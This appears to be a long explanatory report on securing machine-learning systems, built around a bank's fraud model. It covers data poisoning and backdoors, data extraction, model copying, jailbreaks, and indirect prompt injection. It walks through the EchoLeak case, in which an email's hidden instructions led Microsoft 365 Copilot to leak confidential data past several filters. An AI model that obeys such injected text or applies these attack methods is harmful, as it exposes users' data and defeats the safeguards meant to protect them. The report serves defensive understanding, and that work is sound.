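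Once the model has learned the backdoor, ordinary checks are unlikely to detect it. A virus scanner looks for harmful programs, so it misses a poisoned document, which is text. A check on the weights file confirms only that the file has not changed since training, and by then it already contained the backdoor. Tests miss the backdoor unless they include the trigger, and the attacker can choose a phrase that no customer would type. Investigators also cannot rely on looking for odd patterns in what the model has learned, because according to one result in the taxonomy, backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the investigator assumes something about the attack. In the toy model, for example, the bank would want training to pick up a string that appears only in honest payments.

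An attacker can publish a model that contains a backdoor, and a company that downloads the model gets the backdoor too. Researchers have shown that some backdoors persist after the company fine-tunes the model. Vassilev and colleagues say that organisations may be unable to audit weights the way they can often audit open-source code.

Documented poisoning by real attackers is rarer and cruder than the laboratory work. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and took it down in less than a day after users corrupted it. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files, someone submitted variants of one family of ransomware so that classifiers would mislabel it. In all three cases the model kept learning from new inputs after its release.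 Attackers could poison a bank's model in a similar way, but more slowly, if the bank retrains it every few months on recent payments.

### Recovering data and copying models through queries

A model's error is often smaller on the examples it was trained on than on new ones, so an attacker can use the error to guess whether an example was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, and an attacker already has one person's medical record. The attacker runs the record through the model and computes the error. If the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples, the attacker guesses that the person was in the data and therefore has the disease. This attack is called membership inference. It works less well when the model's errors on training examples and new examples are similar.

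Language models can leak text they were trained on. A model continues its input with likely text, so if it has memorised a passage, an attacker can supply the opening to draw out the rest. Researchers have recovered email addresses and phone numbers this way. They have also recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue from its own output. Vassilev and colleagues report that larger models are more prone to this, and that attackers can extract more if they already know more. The answers are not reliable, since a model may attach a real address to the wrong person.

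Developers can remove some duplicates and private details before training, but they probably can't eliminate memorisation without losing accuracy. Theoretical work in the taxonomy shows that for some tasks a model has to memorise some of its training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy.

An attacker can copy a simple model with a few queries. If the bank's service returned scores, a shop could submit a domestic payment of £100 and get 0.1, then a foreign payment of £100 and get 0.3. The shop would then know that the weights are 0.1 and 0.2. For a linear model with 1,000 weights, 1,000 well-chosen queries would be enough.

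Large models are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that attackers cannot recover a model exactly from its answers, and that even finding one that behaves identically takes too much computation in general. So attackers usually collect many of the model's answers and train their own model to give similar ones. They can also steal part of a model. Researchers used queries to commercial language models to work out the size of their internal layers and, up to some mathematical ambiguity, the weights of one layer. A copy can also help with evasion, because the attacker can look for inputs that fool the copy without sending the bank any suspicious payments.

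The attacker can do all of this without opening the files that hold the training data or the weights. The bank's logs would show only a customer with a valid account sending queries and receiving answers. The bank could limit the number of queries or look for odd patterns in them, but determined attackers can get around both measures, for instance by spreading their queries over many accounts.

### Misuse by people with permission

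In a misuse attack, the attacker is a user, often with a paid account. The attacker wants help that developers have trained the language model to refuse, such as help with building weapons. A prompt that gets past such restrictions is called a jailbreak.

Vassilev and colleagues give two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is that developers reward a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones, so an attacker can phrase a request in a way that makes the model favor following instructions. The second is that a model learns to refuse from a much narrower range of examples than the text it learns language from. A request in an unusual form may therefore fall outside the refusal examples even though the model can still interpret it. Attackers can automate the search for prompts that work by having one model write them and another judge the answers.

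Anyone with a model's weights can use an easier method, fine-tuning, which can remove the model's refusals altogether. This applies to every model with published weights.

Firewalls and access controls don't stop a jailbreak, because the user is allowed to send text and the reply contains only text. A jailbreak also doesn't fit well under confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three traditional security properties, since nobody has read a secret, altered the weights or made the service unavailable. For this reason, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on generative systems treats misuse as a separate attacker goal. This seems sensible, because the attacker is deliberately defeating a safeguard. But what a model should refuse is a policy question, which the taxonomy leaves to developers.

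### Prompt injection and the comparison with SQL injection

A user who jailbreaks a model is working against its developer. A third party can also work against the user by placing text where a language model will read it, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI assistant to recommend an interview. Other attackers might try to make the assistant give a false summary, waste time on a long, pointless task, or reveal the user's files. If the model is an agent with tools, the injected text may also lead it to send emails or spend money.

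Security specialists already know a similar attack called SQL injection, which attackers have used for nearly thirty years to read and change whole databases. Many websites keep their records in a database and give it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a visitor types a name into a search box, and the website's program pastes it into a command to find the account with that name. If the visitor types characters that have a special meaning in SQL, the database may treat part of the "name" as a further command.

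The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database the command with a placeholder in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that placeholder. The database interprets the command without using the value, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as an account name to search for.

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection because in both cases instructions and data arrive through one channel. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, warned against the comparison in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C accepts that the two look alike but argues that the likeness misleads people into expecting a similar fix. A database's makers wrote code that treats commands and values differently, but a language model only has text, from which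 it predicts the next token.

A developer can try to create the missing separation by putting markers around an email from outside and telling the model in the system prompt never to follow instructions between them. But the markers and the warning are more text in the same prompt, processed by the same weights as the email, so they make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email but don't rule it out. Training a model to give priority to the system prompt has the same limitation. A filter that blocks known attack phrases is weaker still, because attackers can keep rewording them.

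David C suggests comparing a language model to a "confused deputy" instead, meaning a program that someone with less authority tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually correct this problem in ordinary software, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so developers should limit what it can do rather than count on it never being fooled. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and he tells security teams to treat it as a lasting risk that no product can fully remove. His argument is about current models, though, and someone may yet design one with a real boundary between instructions and data. He also points out that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, long after the technique was discovered, because so many websites relied on databases without protecting them. He fears the same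 will happen as companies add language models to most of their products.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, a group of security researchers, found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential information. Copilot is a language-model assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, and it can read the user's emails and files. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account.

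The attacker needed only an employee's email address, not a password or access to Copilot. The email looked like normal business correspondence and had no malicious attachment, but it contained instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's software searched for relevant material, found the email among the company's documents, and put all of it into one prompt. Following the email's instructions, the model took confidential details from the other documents and wrote them into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's program displayed the answer, it tried to load the image, and the request carried the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

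Microsoft had several defences against this. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but it did not flag the email. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The program also refused to load images from sites that were not on an approved list, but the list included a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses on request, and the data left through that service.

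EchoLeak therefore relied partly on flaws in the surrounding software. The link filter and the approved list had ordinary gaps that programmers could close. Those gaps were harmless by themselves and mattered only because a stranger could use an email to control what the model wrote, which no faulty line of code had caused. Access control could not have helped much, since Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read.

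Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. When the flaw became public on 11 June, Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, also records no exploitation as of that month. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a language-model product in commercial use. EchoLeak is good evidence that such an attack was possible, but only researchers are known to have carried it out.

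The official records describe the flaw much like any other. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the US National Vulnerability Database's rating of 7.5. Both GCVE and Aqua Security file it under injection, in a category for programs that fail to neutralise "special elements" in their input. This category fits SQL injection well, because a misplaced quotation mark can change what a database command does, and a programmer can neutralise it. But an email in plain English has no such elements, and any sentence in it might influence the model.

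Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included removing images and certain links from outside emails before Copilot reads them. Microsoft reportedly also added an option to keep outside emails out of the prompt in some situations. This option would block this route whatever the attacker wrote, but an employee who asked Copilot to summarise the day's customer emails would get a poorer summary, or none.

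## Are drift and biased data security problems?

Models also fail without an attacker. Suppose the bank trained its fraud model two years ago and hasn't updated it since. Customers have begun to buy more from foreign websites, and a new payment app bills them in odd amounts, so the model holds more legitimate payments and misses more fraud than it used to. Specialists call this drift. Bias is in the model from the start, because the training data left some people out or described them wrongly.

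Drift and biased data can both occur without an attacker, and specialists disagree about whether a security framework should cover them. The answer affects who in the bank watches for these problems and what they do when they find one.

### Two kinds of drift

Let x stand for the features of a payment and y for the correct answer, fraudulent or honest. The payments that reach the model follow a joint probability distribution, which has two parts:

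P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) describes how common each kind of payment is, and P(y|x) is the probability that a payment of a given kind is fraudulent. Either can change after training. Engineers often call a change in P(x) data drift or covariate shift, and a change in P(y|x) concept drift.

Suppose payment size is the only feature, and the model misjudges 1% of small payments, 2% of medium ones and 5% of large ones. (A real bank's figures would be lower.) In the training data, 50% of payments were small, 30% medium and 20% large, so the overall error rate was 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.1%. Two years later customers spend more, and the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The error rate for each size is the same, but the overall rate has risen to 2.9%, solely because P(x), the distribution of payment sizes, has changed.

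Now suppose the shares stay as they were, but thieves switch to small payments, which the model scores as safe. It then misjudges 4% of these payments, and the overall error rate rises to 3.6%. Only P(y|x) has changed, because a small payment looks the same as before but is more likely to be a theft.

*From prediction to practice*, a study of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI scan, gives a real example of the first kind. Prostate scans made up 2% to 3% of appointments in the training data and 5% during a 13-month trial on live data. The model's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61, partly because the mix of appointments changed. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who misses a scan than to one who attends, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

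The model's most useful input in that study was the reason for the scan. Staff left it as "None Given" for about 13% to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but later for only 5% to 6%. If staff had become more careful about filling in the field, "None Given" might also have come to mean something different. The two kinds of drift often occur together like this, and it can be hard to tell how much each contributes.

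### The population stability index

A bank can see at once what kinds of payment it is receiving, but it may wait weeks to learn which were fraudulent. Banks therefore often monitor P(x) by itself. A common measure, which they also use for credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the data into bands and adds up one term for each:

PSI = Σ (live share − training share) × ln(live share / training share)

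For the bank whose customers began to spend more, the calculation is:

| Payment size | Training share | Live share | Difference | ln(live / training) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | | | | | 0.241 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a fall in one band can't cancel a rise in another. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the customary reading, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The bank's value of 0.24 is just below the threshold for a substantial change, even though the share of large payments has doubled.

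These levels are conventions, and analysts apply the same ones to a thousand payments as to ten million. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) argues that using the same levels for every sample size signals the need for a new model too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large. Chance matters most when the index is close to one of the levels. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), one feature had drifted enough for its average index to exceed 0.25, but the index was still below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated samples. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the index, so that analysts can use a statistical test instead of a fixed level.

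The index can't detect concept drift, a change in P(y|x) alone, at any threshold, because its formula doesn't include y. When the thieves switched to small payments, every share stayed the same, so the index was exactly zero while the error rate rose from 2.1% to 3.6%. Analysts use the index anyway because, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out, they typically don't yet know the outcomes for the recent sample. To detect concept drift, the bank has to wait for the labels and compare them with the model's predictions.

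### Two medical models after deployment

Medical models are easier to check than most because hospitals record what happens to their patients. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses the Care Assessment Needs model to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Engineers trained one version on records from 2016, and the VA put it into use in January 2019. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied that version's original weights to records from each year from 2016 to 2020, with more than five million patients in each year.

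They looked mainly at the tenth of patients with the highest scores. Of those flagged in 2016, 18.3% went into hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% in 2020. The researchers calculate that this drop meant 18,288 more false alarms. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and most of the changes in the model's inputs came with the pandemic, when patients replaced office visits with telephone and video calls.

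But the model had barely become worse at picking out the right patients. The share of all patients who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.76% in 2016 to 2.97% in 2020. The model always flags a tenth of patients, so when fewer patients have a bad outcome, fewer of the flagged ones are likely to. It caught about 48% of the bad outcomes in both years. If it had caught exactly the same share in 2020 as in 2016, 14.4% of the flagged patients would have had a bad outcome, almost the figure the researchers measured.

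*A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* illustrates the same pitfall. One of its accuracy measures fell from 0.881 to 0.777 as denials became rarer, while AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common denials are, fell by only 0.035. Kolla and colleagues count a change in the outcome rate as a cause of drift, which is reasonable because VA staff had to deal with more false alarms whatever the reason. They also found that the predicted probabilities had become less accurate for the highest-risk patients. Still, retraining the model to rank patients better would have solved only a small part of this problem.

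*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports a clearer decline. The study followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, with no changes to their weights or thresholds. One of them warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.80 before deployment, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69. A slope of 1 means that the predicted risks are spread about right, and a lower slope means that they are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. Sepsis was about as common throughout, so changes in its rate explain little of the decline.

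The decline was much more closely associated with missing and late data, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, than with any change in the patients. Kopanitsa describes these only as associations. He is the only author and keeps the systems anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check the results. If he is right, a hospital could worsen a model's performance by reorganising its laboratory, without leaving any sign of the problem in its firewall logs.

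A hospital can also miss drift by monitoring the wrong metric. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* ran an admissions model over six years of emergency visits. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by their likelihood of admission, rose from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need went from 0.04 to 7.42.

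The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, another simulation on real records, reports that a model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 without retraining, but ended at 0.838 with weekly retraining.

### What organisations find hard to monitor

Most organisations are in a harder position than these researchers, who already had the outcomes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints from people who monitor deployed systems. NIST published the report in March as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

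For checking whether a system still works as intended, the report lists five difficulties:

- Organisations lack systematic ways to compare one model with another.
- They often have no baseline for normal performance, and no threshold at which someone must act.
- They struggle to detect drift and declining performance.
- They lack good ground truth, because labels arrive late, cost too much or never arrive.
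- Tracking a system over a long period takes extra logging and staff time.

Other problems apply to every kind of monitoring. Practitioners said they have no trusted standards for methods and tools, that suppliers and customers share too little information, and that it is unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. Separate servers often keep separate logs, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened.

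The lack of ground truth is probably the worst of these problems for language models. A bank eventually learns about most large frauds from its customers, but nobody marks each of its chat assistant's million daily answers right or wrong. The bank can't tell whether the answers have got worse without labels, even if it can see that customers are asking about different things. The report records what practitioners find difficult, but doesn't measure how often those difficulties cause monitoring to fail.

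### How bias enters a model

Training reduces a model's average error, and a small group has little effect on that average. Women had 7.6% of the operations in VA hospitals in 2013. Suppose engineers train a model on those records, and a change to its weights would lower the error for men by one percentage point but raise it for women by ten. The average error would still fall, since 0.924 × 1 is more than 0.076 × 10, so training would tend to favour that change. The model would also have fewer examples from which to learn patterns particular to women.

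In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on those 2013 records to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model flags, was about 14 percentage points lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 points. The model for deaths showed no clear gap.

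Under-representation may be only part of the reason. The models seemed to rank women about as accurately as men, though the numbers were small. Women had these complications less often, and Davis and colleagues point out that a single cut-off will produce gaps in some measures whenever two groups have different rates. A separate cut-off for women might close much of the gap, but it would also produce more false alarms.

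The researchers then followed the models for ten years, and the gaps between groups changed. Adjusting a model to restore its accuracy across all patients sometimes narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it. No hospital used these models to treat anyone, but a hospital that checks for bias only once, before deployment, could easily miss bias that appears later or that its own adjustments introduce.

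Bias can also come from the labels, and collecting more data of the same kind won't remove it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes the best-known example. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care, meant for people with the greatest medical need. Need is hard to find in a database, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict what each patient would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

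At the score that automatically put a patient forward for extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Without this disparity, Black patients' share of those receiving extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against held-back cost records would not have revealed the bias. The researchers and the developer reduced the bias by 84% by using a label that combined cost with health.

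The bank runs the same risk when it labels a payment "legitimate" because nobody complained. The training data would then show customers who rarely read their statements as never defrauded.

### Does security require an adversary?

On one view, security is about people who want to cause harm. By that definition, the VA had a quality problem and the health-care algorithm was unfair, and calling either a security breach only makes the term less useful. The distinction matters in practice because random tests can measure the damage from drift far better than the damage from an attack. A thief, unlike shoppers who change their habits, searches for payments that the model misjudges. Security staff also know more about intruders than about clinical labels, and might check those labels poorly.

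DSIT (2025), the UK's technology department, made a similar distinction in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then its minister, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the name reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks.

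It is less clear that the institute's focus changed. McKeon (2025) reported a new direction in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. But Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle's written statement to the UK Parliament also describes these priorities as long-standing. In any case, the institute mostly studies what people could do to others with AI, while a bank's framework protects the bank's own model. The institute's name reflects how one government divided up the work, so it is weak evidence about what the bank's framework should cover.

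The opposing view is that a framework should cover every way a model can become untrustworthy, since a patient whom a model overlooks is harmed just as much when nobody intended it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework takes something like this approach. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One combines validity with reliability, and another combines security with resilience. The other five are safety, privacy, fairness, accountability together with transparency, and how well people can explain and interpret what a system does. Drift mostly concerns validity and reliability, while bias mostly concerns fairness.

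So the list supports a broad framework, but it doesn't support calling all of it security, because security is only half of one item out of seven. The other half, resilience, covers more than attacks. NIST counts a system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected changes in its environment or use, and a pandemic is surely one of those. Rao and colleagues put drift under "functionality" and attacks under "security", but admit that their categories overlap. One person at their workshops asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?"

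Ordinary security also deals with fires and human error, which involve no adversary, so the strict form of the first view seems wrong. But drift doesn't fit the three traditional properties well. The weights are still secret, nobody has altered them, and the model still answers every query. It no longer matches the bank's payments, a problem those properties were not meant to describe.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, worked with a partner to analyse 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, and 95% involved no attacker. This supports the broad view, which counts drift and biased data as security problems. *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, which reports the figure and was written by an In-Q-Tel employee (Brennen, 2026), lists data drift and discrimination alongside backdoors and data poisoning as causes of an "AI incident". The figure may undercount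 attacks because the incidents came from public media, and an organisation has little reason to tell a journalist that somebody poisoned its data. The incidents also predate companies connecting language models to their customers' email. Even so, a team that prepared only for attackers would have been unprepared for most of the incidents analysed.

### Fraudsters who adapt

When thieves learn that a fraud model rarely stops small payments, they steal in small amounts. This is evasion in the terms of the previous section. It is also what statisticians call concept drift, since small payments are now more likely to be fraudulent.

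The stability index is almost useless here. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and the thieves switch entirely from large payments to small ones. The share of small payments rises from 0.5 in the bank's original training data to 0.501, and the share of large payments falls from 0.2 to 0.199, so the index is only about 0.000007. The bank will find this drift only by tracking confirmed frauds, which is ordinary quality monitoring.

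Drift caused by customers and drift caused by thieves need different responses, though. If customers have started shopping abroad, the bank can retrain the model and expect it to work until their habits change again. If thieves have changed their behavior to avoid detection, they will test the new model as they tested the old one and adapt again. The bank may then need to retrain faster, reveal less about why it refused a payment, or add a limit that doesn't depend on the model. A team that saw only that accuracy was falling would have no reason to do the last two.

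### Poisoning that looks like drift

A thief who poisons the bank's training data with payments between his own accounts may also set off the drift alarm. If he sends many thousands of foreign payments, the stability index rises, and it looks to the engineers as though customers are travelling more. They treat the alarm as routine maintenance and retrain the model on recent data, which completes the poisoning because that data includes his payments.

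They could have avoided this by finding out which accounts the new payments came from before retraining. That is a security investigation, and they would need to start it before they knew there had been an attack. A careful thief would not set off an alarm, because fifty payments were enough to plant the backdoor in the previous section's toy model, and fifty among ten million would leave the index at practically zero.

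Brennen warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system has gone wrong, and recommends that every organisation decide before deployment what to do with the system in the meantime. Restoring the previous weights is a good response to poisoning, but if the cause is drift, the bank would be replacing a stale model with an even older one. Sending doubtful payments to human reviewers, or temporarily falling back on a few simple rules, is slower and more expensive but makes sense in both cases. This is a good reason to have one team handle the first days of any incident, even if the work is divided once the cause is known, as it would be under NIST's plan for separate guidance on attacks and malfunctions.

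### Weak spots for under-represented groups

Suppose the bank's model misses 40% of fraud at market stalls but only 20% elsewhere, because stalls were rare in the training data. If stalls account for 5% of fraud, the model misses 21% overall, and a manager who sees only that figure won't notice the problem. The higher miss rate at stalls looks unfair to stallholders and their customers, and it is also a security problem, because a thief who discovers it can send all his payments through a stall, where the model will miss 40% of them.

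A forger could similarly exploit a detector of faked videos that works less well on some faces by faking people with those faces. Brennen describes a training exercise in which a data scientist finds bias in such a detector while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Both her scenario and the market stalls are fictional, so they show how an attacker could use bias but not how often this happens.

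If the bank measures its errors for each group separately, as a fairness audit would, it can find the weak spot before a thief does. Stallholders have a good claim to know that the model protects them badly, but publishing the results would also show thieves where the model is weak. The bank might reasonably give the figures to its regulator at once and to the public after it has retrained the model. Disclosing the health-care algorithm's bias did not carry this risk, because no outsider could have used it to steal anything. The people who had chosen cost as the label were the ones who could help, so they needed to hear about the bias as soon as possible.

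## What do the main AI security frameworks contain, and whom do they bind?

Standards bodies, government agencies, non-profits and technology companies have all published frameworks for securing AI, and these draw heavily on one another. A bank that wants to protect its fraud model can take safeguards from them, but hardly any of the frameworks bind it. Two are worth examining in detail because they take opposite approaches. ETSI wrote a new list of requirements for AI, while NIST is adding advice about AI to a framework that organisations already use.

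### ETSI's 13 principles

ETSI published its standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. Its 13 principles cover five phases of an AI system's life, from design to disposal, and each principle contains numbered provisions. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements an organisation must meet to conform and "should" for recommendations.

| Phase | Principle | Mainly for | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
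| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats | Developers, operators, data custodians | 5 | 4 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function and performance | Developers, operators | 9 | 8 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | 7 | 5 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians | 7 | 6 |
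| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 6 | 5 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 6 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 6 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 6 | 2 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Not stated | 5 | 4 |
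| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, operators | 4 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators | 4 | 1 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 |

The standard has 72 provisions, 51 main ones and 21 sub-provisions. Of these, 49 include a requirement and the other 23 only make recommendations. ETSI (2025) had announced "72 trackable principles" in April of that year for an earlier technical specification, TS 104 223. Because the totals match, the structure probably changed little when the specification became a European Standard.

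Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) pointed out that the specification's phases and principles were identical to those in a voluntary code of practice that the UK government had published two months earlier. ETSI replied that the UK's technology department and the NCSC had written the "precursor guidance" and that their work was foundational. The European text's definition of end-users still mentions what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also builds on guidelines for secure AI development from the NCSC and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

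### Who has to do what

ETSI assigns duties to roles, and one organisation can hold several. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator builds it into an organisation's infrastructure or maintains it there. A data custodian controls who may use the data and protects its integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. ETSI also has a role for "affected entities", people and technologies that may never interact with the system. It defines them as "not directly affected" by AI, which presumably means indirectly affected.

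The bank is both developer and operator of the fraud model it trained. If it buys a chat assistant from a supplier, it is only the operator, unless it fine-tunes the assistant on its own data. Adapting a model counts as development, so the bank would then also be a developer and take on the documentation duties in principle 8.

One of those duties is to document how developers obtained training data from public sources such as the web, where the data came from and how the model uses them. ETSI warns that somebody may have poisoned such data and that developers will probably find out only after training, if at all. A sub-provision recommends recording at least the source, such as the web page's address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports a poisoned website, the developer can check whether its pages are in the training data.

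Under another provision, a developer that lets outside customers or partners use its model through a programming interface must apply controls against attacks through that interface. ETSI's example is a limit on how often anyone may query the model, which slows attackers who want to copy or poison it.

ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of the model and test its security again. This is sensible, since retraining makes the old test results obsolete, but it isn't mandatory, and ETSI doesn't define "major".

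### Requirements that an assessor can check

ETSI's recommendations are concentrated in testing and monitoring (principles 9 and 12), where a trained model differs most from written code. Only three of the ten provisions under those principles contain a requirement. Developers and operators must test a system before they release or deploy it, and operators must log what the system and its users do. ETSI only recommends using independent testers, checking whether outputs reveal the model's secrets, and analyzing the logs for signs of drift or poisoning, so an operator could conform to these provisions without anyone reading its logs.

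All six supply-chain provisions, by contrast, contain a requirement. ETSI doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that an assessor can ask to see a supplier's risk assessment, whereas there is no agreed standard for monitoring a model well. Practitioners at NIST's monitoring workshops complained about the lack of one.

One strict requirement is that developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. No developer can fully show this for a language model, because nobody knows how to build one that resists every injected instruction. ETSI seems to accept this under principle 3, where it states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. So an assessor will presumably have to read "withstand" as "make a serious attempt to withstand". ETSI has a separate specification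 on assessing conformity, TS 104 216.

In Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the standard, promises organisations "full confidence in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy, and secure by design". The standard's own wording is more modest and more believable.

The obligations that EN 304 223 creates as a European Standard fall on national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and the Estonian catalogue lists no underlying directive or regulation. A bank has to follow the standard only if it promises to, typically in a contract. ETSI encourages such promises, because an organisation that conforms has to investigate any outside provider it works with and should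 make sure that the provider follows the standard too.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

ETSI's list can be used on its own. NIST assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, and its draft profile (IR 8596) describes what AI changes about each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Megas and colleagues give each outcome a table row, with general points about AI followed by a column for each of the three activities that NIST calls Secure, Defend and Thwart. Each column has a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 ("foundational", which they say doesn't mean low). Where they found nothing specific to AI, they write "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

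Under outcome ID.AM-07, an organisation keeps inventories of certain types of data and the metadata that describe them. For ordinary security, a bank would list its customer databases with their locations and owners. Megas and colleagues give this outcome priority 1 for protecting AI systems. They recommend also tracking where training data came from and any agreements or consents that restrict their use, and treating unexpected modifications as possible signs of poisoning.

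They also call for a record of data changes that exist only in memory. A training program might round the payment amounts, or generate slightly altered copies of rare frauds to give the model more examples. If it never saves the altered payments to a file, an inventory of files would miss some of the training data. For resisting attackers who use AI, however, the same outcome has priority 3 and no new advice.

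Under another outcome, ID.RA-07, an organisation is supposed to assess the risk of each change to its systems, then record and track the change. For AI, the draft calls for version control over hardware, software, settings and training data, which is close to normal practice. It adds that even a small change to a model may bring risks which are "unknowable ahead of time", and that the effect may be impossible to predict without making the change and testing the result. In an ordinary approval process, somebody judges the risk from a description of the change, but here the bank has to retrain a copy of the model and test it first.

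This outcome has priority 2 for protecting AI systems. It has priority 1 in the other two columns, although the advice there is that standard practices apply. The priorities estimate how much an outcome contributes to the purpose of the column, not how much AI changes the work, and Megas and colleagues call the prioritization subjective. A security manager who read only the numbers could miss a place where the bank's usual procedure no longer works. For example, the draft's advice on incident plans has priority 3, although it includes procedures specific to AI, such as restoring an earlier model and reducing what the model can reach.

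Still, the layout is useful because it shows where ordinary security is enough. In the draft's Secure column, NIST tells organisations to apply standard practices for ten of the Identify function's 21 outcomes, including the inventory of hardware and the assessment of critical suppliers. All six outcomes with priority 1 have advice specific to AI. For one of them, NIST suggests sorting network traffic into four groups, so that requests from AI tools are separate from those made by people or other automatic programs.

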